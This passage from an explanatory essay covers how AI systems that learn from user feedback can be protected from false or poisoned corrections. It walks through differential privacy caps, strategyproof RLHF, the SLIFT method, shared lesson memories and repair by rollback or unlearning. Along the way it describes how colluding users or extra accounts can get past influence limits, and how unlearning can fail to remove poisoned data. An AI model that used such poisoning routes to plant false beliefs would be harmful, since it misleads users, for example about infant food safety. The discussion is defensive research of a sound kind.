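None of these rules help when most of the few sources on a subject are wrong. Suppose three of five sources rely on an outdated guideline and propose 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2, while two specialists correctly propose 1.0 and 1.1. The median is 5.0 and Krum picks 5.1. The plain mean, 3.48, is closer to the truth because it includes the specialists' values. Robust rules rely on the majority being honest and well informed, and they treat anyone far from it as an attacker.

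### Capping each person's influence

A developer can also limit how much any one person changes the model, without judging whether that person is right. OpenAI did this crudely for InstructGPT by taking at most 200 prompts from any one account. User-level differential privacy is stricter and guarantees the limit mathematically.

The guarantee compares training with and without everything that one user contributed. Training includes random noise, so each possible outcome has a probability. For every user and every set of outcomes, the method must satisfy

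P(outcome with the user's data) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it)

and the same must hold with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε gives a tighter cap. (Most practical versions also allow a tiny extra probability, δ, that the guarantee doesn't cover.) One possible outcome is that the finished model calls honey safe for a six-month-old.

If ε is 0.1, one user can change the probability of that outcome by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.105. Ten colluding users can change it by a factor of at most e^0.1 to the tenth power, which is e, or about 2.7. If the model had a 1% chance of adopting the false claim without them, it has at most a 2.7% chance with them. The protection weakens quickly as the group grows. Fifty users could change the probability by a factor of up to 148, enough to raise a 1% chance to near certainty.

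The protection also depends on whether the guarantee covers each rating or each user. If it covered each rating, one person with 100 ratings could have as much influence as 100 people with one rating each. Even a guarantee for each user covers only accounts, so an attacker can get around it by opening more of them.

Developers usually provide the guarantee by changing how training combines its updates:

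1. Calculate one update from all of a user's feedback in the batch.
2. Shrink the update if its length exceeds a fixed limit.
3. Add the users' updates together, then add random noise in proportion to the limit.
4. Apply the result, and keep a running total of how much of the allowed ε the training has used.

The method loses accuracy because of the noise, and the loss mostly affects people with rare knowledge. Suppose the limit is 1 and the noise typically shifts each weight's total by 5. If 1,000 users agree on a change of 1 to a weight, the noise barely affects their total of 1,000. If three specialists want to correct an answer that depends on another weight, their total of 3 is smaller than the noise. The limit also restrains ten specialists as much as ten attackers, because it applies regardless of what their corrections contain.

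In return, someone who studies the finished model can learn very little about whether any particular person's conversations were in the training data. This privacy matters a lot when people correct an assistant's advice about their health or marriage.

Large-scale training has not come close to an ε of 0.1 for each user. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) reported that Google had trained more than 20 small next-word prediction models with user-level guarantees for Gboard, its phone keyboard. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) applied user-level guarantees to models with hundreds of millions of weights. VaultGemma, which Google released in 2025, has a billion weights and was trained with differential privacy from the start. But its guarantee has an ε of 2 and covers sequences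 of 1,024 tokens, not users, and Google compared its abilities to those of ordinary models from about five years earlier. At that ε, ten poisoned sequences could in theory change a probability by a factor of 485 million, so the guarantee protects privacy much better than it prevents poisoning. A real attack may be far weaker than this bound allows.

### Removing the reason to exaggerate

Some people give false feedback because it helps them get the result they want. In the earlier example, supporters of answer A could help it win by pretending to dislike its closest rival. A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever everyone else reports.

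Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show how easily existing methods fail this test. One of their examples has two people and two possible answers. Suppose Ann cares only about detail and Ben only about warmth. Answer A has 0.5 of each quality, and answer B has 0.75 of detail and no warmth. If both people are honest, A gives them a total value of 1 and B gives 0.75, so the method picks A. Ann then claims that she likes detail but dislikes warmth just as strongly. A's calculated total falls to 0.5, so the method picks B. Ann's real benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and Ben's falls from 0.5 to 0.

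The damage can be much worse with more people. The researchers prove that a single dishonest person can make one existing method choose an almost worthless policy, again by exaggerating a feature that nobody cares about until it dominates the total.

However, perfect protection can greatly reduce the average value people get. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k people, no fully strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average value, so with 1,000 people the guarantee is at most 0.1%. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about voting. Roughly, a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. Following one voter can be terrible for everyone else, and the two options may both be bad. This is a worst case over all possible preferences, and real groups are likely to agree on much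 more.

Their alternative is approximately strategyproof. It uses each person's comparisons to estimate how much weight that person gives each feature of an answer, then takes the median weight for each feature. To allow for uncertainty, it chooses the policy whose worst plausible score is highest. If three people's true weights for warmth are 0, 1 and 1, the first person gains nothing by reporting −1,000, because the median remains 1.

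The guarantees depend on several assumptions, including that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features and that a policy can vary those features independently. The method also needs a great deal of data from each person. One part of the bound on its losses is proportional to

k × √(d / n)

where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per person. If the number of people grows tenfold, each must make 100 times as many comparisons to keep this term the same. That might suit a small panel of paid raters, but it is unrealistic for users who rarely rate anything. Like any median, it can also override a minority that cares intensely. (Bridging is another partial defence, since extra votes from one side add little to a note's score.)

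### Narrowing what a correction changes

The defences so far determine how much a person's feedback counts. A developer can also control how widely it applies, so that a mistake or a personal preference does less harm. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, built a system called SLIFT for this purpose. It splits each message into separate points and has the model sort them into three categories:

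- Fix: something every good answer to the original request needs, such as a correct fact or the length the user asked for.
- Spec: an optional refinement, such as an analogy with cooking.
- Null: anything that gives no reliable guidance about that request, such as asking for an unrelated poem.

The system trains two LoRA adapters and leaves the underlying model unchanged. One adapter learns from the Fix points by self-distillation, the method described for follow-up messages. The other learns to detect when an answer lacks a refinement from the Spec points that would suit the request. It either leaves the answer alone or writes a short instruction for revising it. Null points have no effect on training.

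In real conversations, the smaller of the two models tested classified only 19% of the points as Fix, 43% as Spec and 38% as Null. So most of what users said gave no reason to change the default answer for everyone. The table gives average scores on MemoryBench, which tests learning from simulated feedback.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Ministral3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No training on feedback | 49.17 | 49.81 |
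| Self-distillation on whole messages | 49.56 | 48.69 |
| SLIFT, Fix points only | 51.88 | 51.42 |
| SLIFT, complete | 55.85 | 53.22 |

Training on whole messages hardly helped one model and made the other slightly worse. When Li and colleagues sent Fix and Spec points through the same adapter, Ministral scored 51.05, lower than when they ignored the Spec points. But part of the gain comes from unusually good feedback. An AI annotator judged that 97% of the MemoryBench tasks came with fully usable feedback, compared with 50% of tasks from real conversations. With real feedback, Ministral improved by about 4 points at following exact instructions and did no better on a knowledge test.

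SLIFT limits the effect of people's tastes much better than the effect of false facts. The model itself determines what belongs under Fix. If it classifies the claim about honey as a correction, the claim goes into everyone's default answers. The opposite error could exclude a minority's needs, for example if the model classified a blind user's request for picture descriptions as an optional refinement. The second adapter also receives only the request and the draft answer, not the user's identity, so it can't apply a preference only to the person who expressed it.

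### Lessons in an external memory

Another way to limit the damage from wrong corrections is to keep all corrections out of the model's weights. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, gave AI agents a shared memory of written lessons and left the models' weights frozen. The agents attempted 97 simulated banking tasks four times each and could search about 700 policy documents. After each attempt, the agent was told whether it had succeeded. In one version of the experiment, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. It then wrote a short rule for that situation, which agents could look up in later attempts.

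| Agent | Without memory | Told only whether it succeeded | Also given corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | not tested | 39.7% |

These are average success rates over the four attempts. The gains appeared after the first attempt, when the memory was no longer empty. They also depended on repeating the same tasks, with some variation in the conversation, so they don't show that the lessons help with new kinds of task. With corrections, Mistral repeated a success on the next attempt only 65% of the time, so a correct rule in memory did not guarantee that the agent would find it and apply it properly.

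The feedback in this experiment was always right, and the researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. How well the system copes with wrong corrections is still unknown, and two features of its design could increase the harm they do. Agents were told never to contradict or weaken a rule marked as verified, which protects good rules from bad evidence but would protect a false rule just as well. A model could also use lessons that another model had written. Mistral's success rate rose to 28.9% when it used the memory Claude had built, so a false lesson could presumably spread to other models and remain after the model that wrote it is replaced.

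### Restoring, deleting, tracing and unlearning

Tests before release, like those in Cursor's five-hour cycle, catch some errors that get past the earlier defences. The rest need repair, and the right method depends on where the system stored the error.

| Repair | What it removes | What it may miss or damage |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring a checkpoint | Everything the weights have learned since | Loses good corrections; leaves memories and documents alone |
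| Deleting a memory entry | That entry, for everyone who shares the memory | Copies of the entry and lessons derived from it |
| Tracing an answer | Nothing, but it suggests what to remove | Errors with many small causes |
| Unlearning | Some or all of the effect of chosen examples | Remnants of the error; related knowledge |

Restoring a checkpoint removes an error completely if the checkpoint was saved before the error entered. It can also be quick, as when OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day. But an error that goes unnoticed for 90 days in a system that updates every five hours could have entered 432 versions ago. If the error persisted after it first appeared, the developer can find the first faulty version in about nine tests by repeatedly testing the middle version of the remaining range. Going back that far would discard three months of good corrections.

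The developer could recover those corrections by retraining from the old checkpoint on all the later feedback except the false part. This requires a lot of computing and complete records. It is also imperfect, because people gave the later feedback in response to versions that already contained the error.

Deleting an entry from an external memory takes much less work, and the model can't look up text that no longer exists, but finding every copy is difficult. The memory system that Tablan and colleagues used merges new lessons into similar old ones and writes general lessons from groups of related entries. A false lesson could survive in a summary after someone deletes the original, unless the system records which entries each summary came from.

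When the error is in the weights, the developer may not know which feedback caused it. Influence functions estimate how much each training example contributed to an answer:

influence of example z on answer q ≈ g_q · H⁻¹ · g_z

Here g_q and g_z are the gradients of the answer and the example, and H is a matrix that adjusts for how the rest of the training data constrains the weights. Without this adjustment, the false answer about honey in the earlier three-weight example scores 4 for the porridge recipe and 0 for the answer about tax.

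*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied an approximate version of influence functions to models with up to 52 billion weights. The scores identify examples that may have caused a behavior, but the developer can confirm this only by retraining without them. Thumbs ratings are harder to trace than written answers, because each vote first changes a reward model, which then changes the answers. There may also be no single user responsible for an error, for example if a million users each rated flattery slightly too highly.

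It is simpler to record where each piece of feedback came from, when it arrived and which checkpoints used it. The developer can then remove all feedback from a bad source without inferring its role from the weights. These records are sensitive, though, because they link people to what they told the assistant.

Unlearning aims to make a model behave as if it had never trained on certain examples. Retraining without them achieves this exactly. In *Machine Unlearning* (2019), Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the computation needed for retraining by dividing the data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining their predictions. Deleting an example then requires retraining only one model. However, each model learns from less data, which can make the combined predictions less accurate.

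Approximate methods adjust the finished model instead, for example by training it to make the unwanted answer less likely. They often hide information without removing it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger took models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts and retrained them on some of those facts. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues found that such methods also failed to remove the effects of deliberately false or harmful training data.

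Removing a false correction is in some ways easier than removing a secret. The developer only needs to stop the model from acting on the claim, even if an expert could still recover traces of it, and can teach the right answer at the same time. Deeb and Roger's results also suggest that facts learned late in training are easier to remove than facts from pretraining. But a pooled system never stops training, and any later round could revive a claim that unlearning hid without erasing. After removing the claim about honey, a developer should check the model's porridge recipes as well as its answer to the direct question, and repeat both checks after every update.
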